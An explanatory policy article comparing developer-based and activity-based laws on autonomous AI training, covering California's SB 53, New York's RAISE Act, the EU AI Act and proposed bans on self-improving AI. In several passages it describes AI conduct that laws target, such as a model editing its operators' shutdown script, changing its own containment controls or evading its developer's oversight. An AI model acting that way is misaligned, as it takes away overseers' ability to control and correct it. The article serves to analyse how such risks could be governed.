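# Activity-based and developer-based rules on autonomous AI training

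## What are the two ways of writing a rule on autonomous AI training?

Autonomous AI training is the use of an AI system to design, run and judge the training of a new AI system, with few or no human decisions. The new system, called a successor model, may replace the model that helped make it, and may then help make the next one. When each model in the chain helps build a more capable one, researchers call the process recursive self-improvement. Jack Clark of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expects that AI systems may soon be able to "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors on their own", according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*.

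A legislature can limit autonomous AI training in two ways. A developer-based rule places duties on a defined class of AI developers, usually the largest ones. An activity-based rule prohibits or licenses the training itself, whoever does it and whatever model they use. Both kinds may cover a large AI company that trains its next model automatically, but only an activity-based rule would cover someone outside the defined class who does the same thing.

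### One cycle of an autonomous training loop

An autonomous training loop is ordinary model development without most of the human decisions. Suppose someone sets up a loop to make a model better at writing computer programs. One cycle could run as follows.

1. The model reads the results of earlier training runs and proposes a change, for instance more practice on long programs.
2. It produces the data or code that the change requires. In this case it writes 20,000 programming exercises, attempts each of them several times, and keeps the attempts that pass automatic tests.
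3. It writes the settings for a training run and launches the run on rented chips. The run adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside a model that determine its output) and yields a candidate successor.
4. It evaluates the candidate and the current model on the same exercises, which neither of them has seen in training.
5. If the candidate scores higher, the loop keeps it. Otherwise the loop discards it and logs the failure.
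6. The surviving model takes over the job and starts again at step 1.

Step 6 makes the process recursive. If the original model stays in charge and trains one candidate after another, the candidates may get better, but the process that makes them does not. The result also depends heavily on step 4, because "better" means only "scores higher on this evaluation". Chen, Wang and Qu focus on this dependence in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers. They call a loop bounded when it improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended when the system can also change the evaluator or the improvement process. The loop above is bounded as long as the model cannot rewrite the exercises in step 4.

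Chen and colleagues also sort loops by how much a person is involved. In the first kind, a person reviews every change. In the second, evaluation runs automatically, and a person audits the outcomes and decides which models to deploy. In the third, the closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its improvements without human review. Nearly all the work in the survey is of the second kind, though the survey covers only published research, and the most advanced companies do not publish everything. A legal ban on "autonomous" training has to specify where in this range training becomes autonomous.

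The rule also has to define training. An AI system can improve without any change to its parameters, through better instructions, tools and stored notes in the software around the model, called the harness. The largest group of papers in the survey (393) concerns improvement during use, most of which does not change the parameters. A rule that covers only training would miss much of this improvement.

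### Fine-tuning, open weights and training compute

The developer of the model in step 1 first trained it on an enormous body of text, which takes thousands of chips and weeks or months, so few people could afford to build such a model from scratch. The training run in step 3 needs only a copy of the model, because it is fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data and with far less computing.

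Such copies are easy to get. Parameters are also called weights, and anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. The user needs no account with the developer, and the developer cannot see what the user does with the copy or switch it off.

Many laws and bills measure models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into the training. The unit is the FLOP, one such operation. For the usual kind of language model a simple estimate works well:

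training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. The factor of 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires per token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

A developer that trains an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens uses about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A researcher who then fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens uses 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is 150,000 times less. A loop of a thousand such cycles uses 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, still under 1% of the original training. Several laws cover a model or its developer above a compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The researcher would need more than two million cycles to use that much.

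However, this estimate counts only training and omits the compute used to generate text in steps 2 and 4, which is roughly two operations per parameter per token. If the model writes a billion tokens of attempts to keep 100 million, generating them takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than three times as much as the training run that follows. Whether a legal threshold includes this compute depends on how the drafters define training compute. Even if they include all of it, the total for a thousand cycles is still several hundred times below 10²⁶ FLOP.

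### How much AI research AI already does

In September 2026, Anthropic began to publish figures on Claude's role in its AI research and development, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from about 1% six months earlier, and collaborates on more than 90%, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL. It does none of the measured work fully autonomously. A month later, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. Some components were becoming automatic, but humans were still involved.

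The two companies measured different things, so both can be right. Anthropic's figure is a share of tasks. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude rate how automated each kind of task was, so the model was rating its own contribution. AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work while a person gives high-level instructions and supervises. Even if AI leads a high share of tasks, the work as a whole may not go faster if people remain the bottleneck.

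The independent evaluator METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. But as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

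Google's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the phrase as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. By that definition, every large AI company practises recursive self-improvement today. By a stricter definition, which requires that no human take part, Anthropic reports none. A legal ban on fully autonomous AI research would therefore cover none of the work Anthropic measured in August, while a ban on AI-led research would cover about a quarter of it.

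### Developer, model or conduct

"AI legislation" is a loose label. American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026). *Mapping AI Policy*, their paper, distinguishes bills partly by the actor they target, along a chain from chip makers through cloud providers and model developers to end users. This works well when people stay in one role. But someone who downloads a model and fine-tunes it is an end user of one model and the developer of another, and a rule for "developers" may or may not be meant to cover that person.

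So it helps to ask instead what fact must be true before the rule applies. The fact may concern a developer, a model or a piece of conduct. Here is an invented sentence of law for each.

- Developer: "A company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP shall publish a plan for managing the risks of the AI systems that it uses in its own research."
- Model: "No person shall put into use a model whose training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an accredited evaluator has tested it."
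- Conduct: "No person shall operate a process in which an AI system trains and evaluates successor models, unless a human being approves each training run."

In the table, different people run the thousand-cycle loop on the 70-billion-parameter model. The last row replaces the loop with a larger project, for comparison.

| Who does what | Developer sentence | Model sentence | Conduct sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
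| A frontier company runs the loop unattended | Applies | Does not apply | Forbids it |
| A two-person laboratory runs the loop unattended | Does not apply | Does not apply | Forbids it |
| The same laboratory approves each training run | Does not apply | Does not apply | Allows it |
| A frontier company trains a new model above 10²⁶ FLOP and approves each run | Applies | Applies | Allows it |

A frontier company here means a developer of the most compute-intensive models, though the exact test differs between laws. The loop is identical in the first two rows, but the developer-based rule covers only one of the two operators. The activity-based rule treats them alike. It doesn't cover the last row, which produces the most powerful model in the table, because a person approved each run.

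In practice, the model sentence is mostly a version of the developer-based rule rather than a third way of writing it. A model cannot carry out a duty, so the law has to assign the duty to a person, usually whoever trained the model. The two versions can give different results when a model changes hands. If the laboratory had downloaded a model that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the model sentence might well have covered the laboratory, depending on whether the count for a fine-tuned model includes the compute used to train the original.

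Developer-based rules also vary in how they identify the developers they cover. A company can work out before a training run starts whether it will cross a compute threshold, but training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year. A revenue test needs only the company's accounts and exempts universities and small firms, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up that has not sold anything yet. A test of research spending would cover the start-up. Revenue and spending tests look at the company rather than any single model, so a rule that relies on them alone is a form of entity-based regulation. A legislature can also name the companies, which makes it clear whom the rule binds until a new company appears. Drafters can combine these tests. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to single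 out the large ones.

An activity-based rule can forbid the conduct outright, require a licence for it, or allow it on a condition, such as the human approval in the sample sentence. In each case, the rule must describe the conduct precisely enough that people can tell whether they are engaged in it, which is harder than it looks from the sample sentence. It normally must also set a mental element, meaning what a person must have known or intended for the conduct to be an offence. A developer-based rule needs less of this detail because a company's size is a matter of record.

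Which kind of rule seems better depends on the harm one fears. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that an intervention works better the more precisely policymakers identify the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. With autonomous training, people disagree about the harm. If the worry is that a handful of companies will lose control of very capable models, or will advance faster than anyone can supervise, then the rule should bind those companies, and covering a two-person laboratory is a distraction. But a list of companies leaves out everyone else who can download a model, which matters if the worry is unattended training itself, whoever runs it.

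Research supports the first worry somewhat more, at least for now. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement is strongest where a reliable check exists, such as a proof checker or a test suite, and that limits on compute and outside feedback still hold back open-ended self-improvement. The shortage of compute limits a small laboratory far more than a large company. But about three-quarters of the papers in the survey date from 2026, and the field is too new to show much about what a patient operator could do with a strong downloaded model in two years.

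A rule can name both an actor and an activity: "No company with annual revenue above $500 million shall operate a process in which an AI system trains and evaluates successor models, unless a human being approves each training run." This forbids less than the conduct sentence does, because it is developer-based in whom it covers, so the two-person laboratory may keep running its loop unattended. The regulator must still prove that a forbidden process took place, as under a pure activity-based rule. A legislature can also combine the two approaches by forbidding the loop to everyone and adding reporting duties for the largest companies. Either statute could be titled "a ban on self-improving AI", but the laboratory's unattended loop would be illegal only under the second.

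## Whom do the existing developer-based laws bind?

California, New York and the European Union have the main developer-based laws on advanced AI. All three use training compute to determine which models they cover, so they mostly bind the few companies that can afford very large training runs. None forbids an autonomous training loop. A covered company may let its models design and train their own successors as long as it meets the law's duties, most of which concern assessing and reporting risks. A voluntary accord between the White House and six companies adds outside audits but does not limit such loops.

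### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) has two triggers, one based on compute and one on revenue. The compute trigger applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely). A 400-billion-parameter model trained on 42 trillion tokens slightly exceeds this threshold. Anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer.

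A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Because affiliates' revenue counts, a rich company can't avoid the test by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no revenue.

When releasing a new frontier model, every frontier developer must publish a short report on matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks from its models.

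Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each company sets its own risk thresholds in the framework. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how involved outside evaluators were.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that barely passes the revenue test. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A start-up that has trained a model above 10²⁶ operations but has little revenue must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine if it fails to.

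SB 53 has no clause on territory. A frontier developer can be any "person", so the definition fits a laboratory in Beijing as well as one in San Francisco. To penalise the Beijing laboratory, though, the Attorney General would first have to persuade a California court that it had jurisdiction.

SB 53 addresses large frontier developers' internal use of AI, which can include using AI to build AI. Critics have called internal use a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals (Fortune, 2026). Under SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of its internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies.

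Whether this covers an autonomous training loop depends on the narrow definition of catastrophic risk. There must be a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

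The last item on the list could cover a loop that might produce an uncontrollable successor, but no item covers a loop that only makes AI research much faster. A company could therefore automate all of its AI research, conclude that the loop posed no catastrophic risk, and never tell the public that the loop existed.

The reports on new models don't close this gap. SB 53 requires them when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. A company that keeps a new model to itself and uses it only to train the next one doesn't have to report on it.

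Under SB 53, however, a large frontier developer can bind itself. It must comply with its own framework, so a promise there that a person will approve every training run becomes legally enforceable. The company can drop the promise later, but it must publish the revised framework and justify the change within 30 days.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The codified text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

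The amended law, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely. It has the same compute and revenue triggers, the same definition of catastrophic risk and almost the same list of topics for the framework. Like SB 53, it requires reports on internal use, but a company that wants a schedule other than quarterly needs the agreement of the regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

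New York is stricter in several other respects. It gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum penalty, which again applies only to large frontier developers, is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement that names their main owners, renew it at least every two years and pay a share of the regulator's costs. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders can see which companies accept that the law covers them.

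Unlike SB 53, the RAISE Act has a territorial clause. It applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York State. The developer's location makes no difference, so the law covers a Chinese company that offers a large enough model to customers in New York. It does not cover accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

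The amendments also removed a feature that matters for successor models. The original Act identified large developers by their spending on compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments replaced this test with the revenue test. A start-up with no sales therefore no longer counts as a large developer, however much it spends on training.

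The other change removed a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains similar abilities. According to a summary on JD Supra, the original Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million. Distillation is an obvious way for a frontier model to help make a cheaper successor, so the clause would have covered some successors trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

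### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets a lower threshold. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models and heavier duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". As a rough test, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that create systemic risk, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

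Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land.

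The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. According to EUbusiness, providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began. Under the Act as adopted, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could therefore be fined $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

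These duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are established, as Chambers notes. In exceptional cases they also apply to someone who modifies another company's model.

The EU's treatment of internal use is less clear. The Act's preamble lists the risk of models "training other models" as an example of systemic risk. The preamble creates no duties, but it helps courts interpret the law, so a provider whose model is on the EU market has reason to assess how that model might train successors. Neither American law contains anything so close to recursive self-improvement.

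But the preamble also exempts models that a company uses for purely internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A successor model that never leaves the laboratory might well qualify. The company could argue that the model is only a research tool, and the Commission could answer that the research is essential to the company's next product. The preamble doesn't settle which is right.

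The three laws can give different results for the same company. The table applies them to four invented developers that each release their largest model in California, New York and the EU.

| Developer | SB 53 | RAISE Act, from 2027 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $20 billion, largest model 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | All duties, with fines | All duties, with fines | Systemic-risk duties |
| No revenue, largest model 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Basic duties, no fines | Basic duties, no fines | Systemic-risk duties |
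| Revenue of $2 billion, largest model 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None | Systemic-risk duties |
| Revenue of $2 billion, largest model 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | None | None | General duties |

As the third developer's case shows, revenue alone does not create duties under either American law. Neither law applies to a rich company that never trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, however good its models are and however it makes them.

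### The White House Accord

The federal government has instead named the companies. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements.

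The accord calls for four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether the models behave as their developers intend) during training and after release. An internal team and an independent outside auditor should each check that these controls work. A committee of independent board members should oversee the whole arrangement.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed that each will form its internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, and that minimum internal standards for the controls will be due a month later. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

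The accord is voluntary, though it mentions that laws or regulations might follow. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes its terms as an instruction to the industry to police itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

The accord goes further than the American statutes on outside auditing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large frontier developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but not to hire an auditor. The accord also extends to training, so an auditor could in principle examine how a company controls a model that trains other models. However, none of the commitments that Mascellino and Stan describe limits the use of AI to build AI, and the accord does not bind foreign developers or American companies that did not sign.

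A second federal scheme would affect internal use more directly. In August 2026 the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", but it did not publish the framework. The Center for American Progress describes these models as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Fortune reports that the government would hold a submitted model in a secure environment for a 30-day review, during which the company's own employees would have limited access to it. If so, a company that chose to participate could make little use of the model to train a successor during those 30 days.

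### The case for a compute threshold

All three laws start from training compute, although legislators fear dangerous capability. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler gave the standard reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute correlates with capability, because models that train on more data with more parameters have generally been able to do more. It is a number, so a company and a regulator can agree on it. A company can estimate it before training begins, but can test for dangerous capabilities only once a model exists. Outsiders can also check it to some extent, since large training runs need large numbers of chips, which someone has to sell or rent out.

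A threshold of 10²⁶ operations has the further advantage of exempting nearly all universities and small companies, which could not afford that much computation, without having to define "small". A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach the threshold, which would cost roughly $140 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour.

Heim and Koessler recommended compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and they accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk. They argued that evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards are needed. They also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures over time. The EU Act roughly follows this design, since it treats 10²⁵ operations as a presumption that evidence can overturn, while the American laws use 10²⁶ as a fixed boundary.

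### The case for covering companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI companies themselves, whatever models they train, rather than start from compute. Their sample trigger applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI models in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

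Ball and Ramakrishnan base part of their case on events in September 2024. That month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI also released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Many people had instead expected the next leading model to be a much larger version of its predecessors. Alongside o1, OpenAI released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

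These laws also show how hard it is to define training compute. A definition has to specify whether to count the compute used when one model writes training examples for another, when a run fails halfway and has to be restarted, and when a model keeps learning while customers use it.

The hardest question for these laws is whether a new model should count as covered because a covered model helped invent it through automated research. A company might use a covered model to discover a better design for AI models, then train a new model with that design for less than the threshold. If the new model should count as covered, the law needs a way to divide credit between the covered model and the human researchers, and to decide how many generations of successors are also covered.

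Under a company-based trigger, a company's duties don't depend on which model is new or how much compute went into it. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that covered companies disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in the systems they are training, storing or using. A major decision between these regular disclosures would need its own disclosure, even if the company described it as a new form of training rather than a new model.

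They add that some dangers aren't specific to any single model. A company may fail to protect a valuable training method from theft, or an employee may sabotage its safety systems. The company may also use a model with undetected flaws to create new models or to monitor its own research. Those flaws can then spread through everything the company builds, and a law that regulates models one by one is poorly suited to detecting this.

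Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of dropping the proxies and covering any model shown to have a dangerous property, because a company that would come under regulation by finding such a property has a reason not to look for it. The federal framework defines covered models by their capabilities, so it might create a similar incentive if it became mandatory.

A company could try to stay below a spending trigger by dividing its spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few leading firms. This seems right for the American companies, but a regulator would have a harder time with a private foreign company whose accounts it cannot inspect.

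### When a trigger stops tracking its purpose

Legislators write a proxy into law because they cannot directly measure what worries them. In 2024 Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI named the failure of such proxies the governance misspecification problem. A rule is misspecified when its proxy does not serve the rule's purpose, either because the drafters chose badly or because the technology changed. The rule may then miss cases that the legislature wanted to cover, or burden people the legislature had no reason to worry about.

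SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Act all count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The legal total therefore need not fall when a developer shifts compute to reinforcement learning from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The usual objection to compute thresholds, that progress now depends less on pretraining, rests partly on a misunderstanding of the laws. The EU Act's preamble also counts the compute used to generate training data. The American laws do not mention it, which matters for a training loop because generating examples can take more compute than training on them.

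The criticism is stronger for the compute a model uses while answering. A reasoning model often performs better if it has longer to think, but none of the three laws counts the compute used for that thinking. If two companies used the same model and one gave it a hundred times as much compute per question, the model's training compute would be the same for both. Running a hundred copies together as a research team wouldn't change the training compute either.

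Better training methods also make the threshold less effective, even if pretraining remains just as important. Suppose a large company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and the model discovers a training method that needs only a third as much compute. The company then uses this method to train an equally capable successor from scratch with about 7 × 10²⁵ operations.

Under SB 53 the company remains a large frontier developer, because it *has trained* a frontier model and its revenue hasn't changed, but the successor is not a frontier model. The framework and the internal-use summaries concern the company's "frontier models", so the company can use the successor to train the next generation without including the successor in either. The RAISE Act works the same way. In the EU the successor is still above 10²⁵ operations, but two more such improvements would bring an equally capable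 model below that threshold, and the Commission would then have to designate it.

If the company had instead fine-tuned the original model, the compute for the original run would count toward the successor's total, and the successor would be a frontier model. So the American laws cover a modest improvement to an old model but may not cover a much better new design, which a rule about self-improving AI has more reason to cover.

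This weakness comes from the duties more than from the trigger. For now, compute identifies the leading companies reasonably well. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed today's thresholds, and a company needs to exceed a threshold only once to be covered. They also discuss a hybrid law that would use a compute threshold to identify the company and then cover all of its risky activities. SB 53 already uses compute to identify the company, but its duties are narrower. If they applied to every AI system that a large frontier developer builds or uses in its research, the efficient successor would be covered too.

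Spending and revenue are also proxies, and they can become less accurate over time. If AI takes over more of the research, a laboratory may need fewer researchers and get better results from each chip, so a new competitor might reach the frontier for less than $1 billion a year. Or AI spending may grow so much that the same threshold covers dozens of ordinary firms. Inflation also brings more firms over any fixed threshold. A spending test must also define which spending counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan's draft defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" by the purpose of the work, which brings back some of the difficulty of defining conduct. Still, the list of leading companies changes much more slowly than the list of leading models, which gives legislators more time to correct a mistake.

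The European Commission can change the EU thresholds itself, but California needs a new law to change its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review those definitions every year and send its recommendations to the legislature. The review must consider whether a developer can tell before training if the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check this. New York's regulator can add reporting duties by regulation, and its annual reports, which start in 2028, must include any changes it recommends to the law.

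Updates can keep a threshold close to the frontier, but they don't address dangerous work behind it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that covering the largest companies may not be enough if highly dangerous capabilities spread to many developers, and that they have no very good answer to this problem. They write that strict rules on using or possessing powerful models might become necessary, but would threaten personal liberty and might not work without cooperation between countries. California's legislature raised a similar concern when it passed SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

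## What would the proposed limits on self-improving AI prohibit, and for whom?

In late 2026, lawmakers in Washington, Sacramento and London proposed five bills on self-improving AI or on superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than any human. None is law yet. The laws in force in California and the EU let a company automate its research as long as it assesses and reports the risks, while the four American bills would stop or slow that work.

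Several of these bills appear in headlines as limits on self-improving AI, but they would forbid different things. A legislature can forbid a process, such as using AI to train successor models, forbid building a system with certain abilities by any method, or let AI improve AI only as fast as a regulator allows. It must separately decide whom to bind. The Sanders and Casar bill would bind everyone and Becker's would bind about five companies, while the public accounts of Khanna's and McNerney's bills are consistent with either approach.

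### Bans on the process

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, announced the Human Control Over AI Act in late September 2026. He had not yet introduced the bill and had shared only a summary with the broadcaster CNBC, so this account relies on reporting rather than the bill's text. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* that the bill would ban models that recursively self-improve and models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own initiative.

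Khanna's bill would forbid changes that a model makes to its own shutdown controls, as well as autonomous training of successor models. Either can happen without the other. For example, a model that edits the script its operators use to switch it off has removed a safeguard but hasn't trained anything.

The ban would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would write safety rules, license the training and deployment of models, and audit the most advanced ones. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier laboratory and report to the agency. In effect, the ban would become a licensing system, and a company could eventually run a training loop lawfully if it had permission.

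It is less clear who would need that permission. According to Stan, the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. If the ban covers everyone and the agency only prioritizes these four companies, a two-person laboratory running an unattended loop on a downloaded model would have to stop and seek approval from an agency busy with much larger companies. If the whole bill applies only to the four, the "ban on self-improving AI" would be a licensing rule for them, and the laboratory could carry on. So could Meta, which signed the White House accord but isn't among the four.

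The reported penalties don't settle this. Employees who disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems would face criminal charges, and so would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The most serious offence, a crime against humanity, would be deploying a model that destroys civilian populations. None of these offences clearly covers a person who runs a forbidden loop with every safeguard switched on and keeps the resulting model in the laboratory, though the bill may well punish that in some other way, such as with a civil fine.

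In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney has proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The bill was part of a package that lawmakers introduced on December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes the package as combining the moratorium with safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. The moratorium appears to be Senate Bill 11, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz mentions in passing as "an outright moratorium" in *RTFB* (2026), a commentary on two of the other new bills.

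The press reports are too brief to show how the pause would work. According to The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), it would apply to the development of recursive self-improvement technology. This is a journalist's paraphrase, and the bill may define the term much more narrowly. Read literally, it would cover not only running a self-improvement loop but also a programmer who writes the software for one without starting it, and a university group that finds a better way for models to evaluate their successors.

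These reports also leave out who would have to stop, what would end the pause and what the penalty would be. The first omission matters most. The pause would be an activity-based rule if it covered everyone in California, and the two-person laboratory would then have to switch off its loop. If it covered only frontier developers, it would be a developer-based rule like California's SB 53, but with a much stricter duty. The San Francisco Focal describes the Becker and McNerney bills together as attempts to slow self-improvement "in frontier AI models", which weakly suggests the narrower scope.

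McNerney has a second bill that would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. The state could use the pause to put those evaluators in place, but nothing in the reports indicates that either bill depends on the other.

### A ban on the capability

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence however it is produced. They unveiled their bill on September 23, 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), and the Washington Examiner describes it as introduced (*Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar write that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" such systems. The summary contains no compute threshold, revenue test or list of companies, so on its face the ban covers a university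 or a student with a rented chip as well as OpenAI.

A system counts as superintelligence if it meets either of two definitions. The general definition covers systems that "exhibit[] or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance over a broad range of tasks. The second covers systems capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system with narrow skills might meet only the second definition, for example if it were extraordinarily good at cyberattacks.

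Researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for systems well beyond the best human experts, but under the general definition a system need only match humans, and the summary doesn't specify which humans. The leading models of 2026 already outperform most people at programming, mathematics and translation. If the comparison is with an average adult, some existing products may count as superintelligence, and the ban would outlaw them. The ban would mostly affect future systems if the comparison is with the best expert in each field. Unless the full text of the bill is more precise than the summary, the new agency or a court would have to decide which comparison applies.

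Without the phrase "can easily be modified", a developer could avoid the ban by training a model to just below the forbidden level, publishing the weights, and leaving the last bit of fine-tuning to users. The phrase also extends the ban to models that do not yet have the forbidden abilities, to an extent that depends on what "easily" means.

Rough cost estimates show how widely the word can be interpreted. With chips at $2 an hour, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take one chip about 29 hours and cost about $60. A loop of a thousand such cycles would cost about $250,000 if the model also writes ten tokens of practice text for every token it trains on. Almost anyone could afford the single run, while a large company could easily afford the loop but most students could not. Money also isn't the only possible measure, since a $60 modification might require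 a method that only a few people know.

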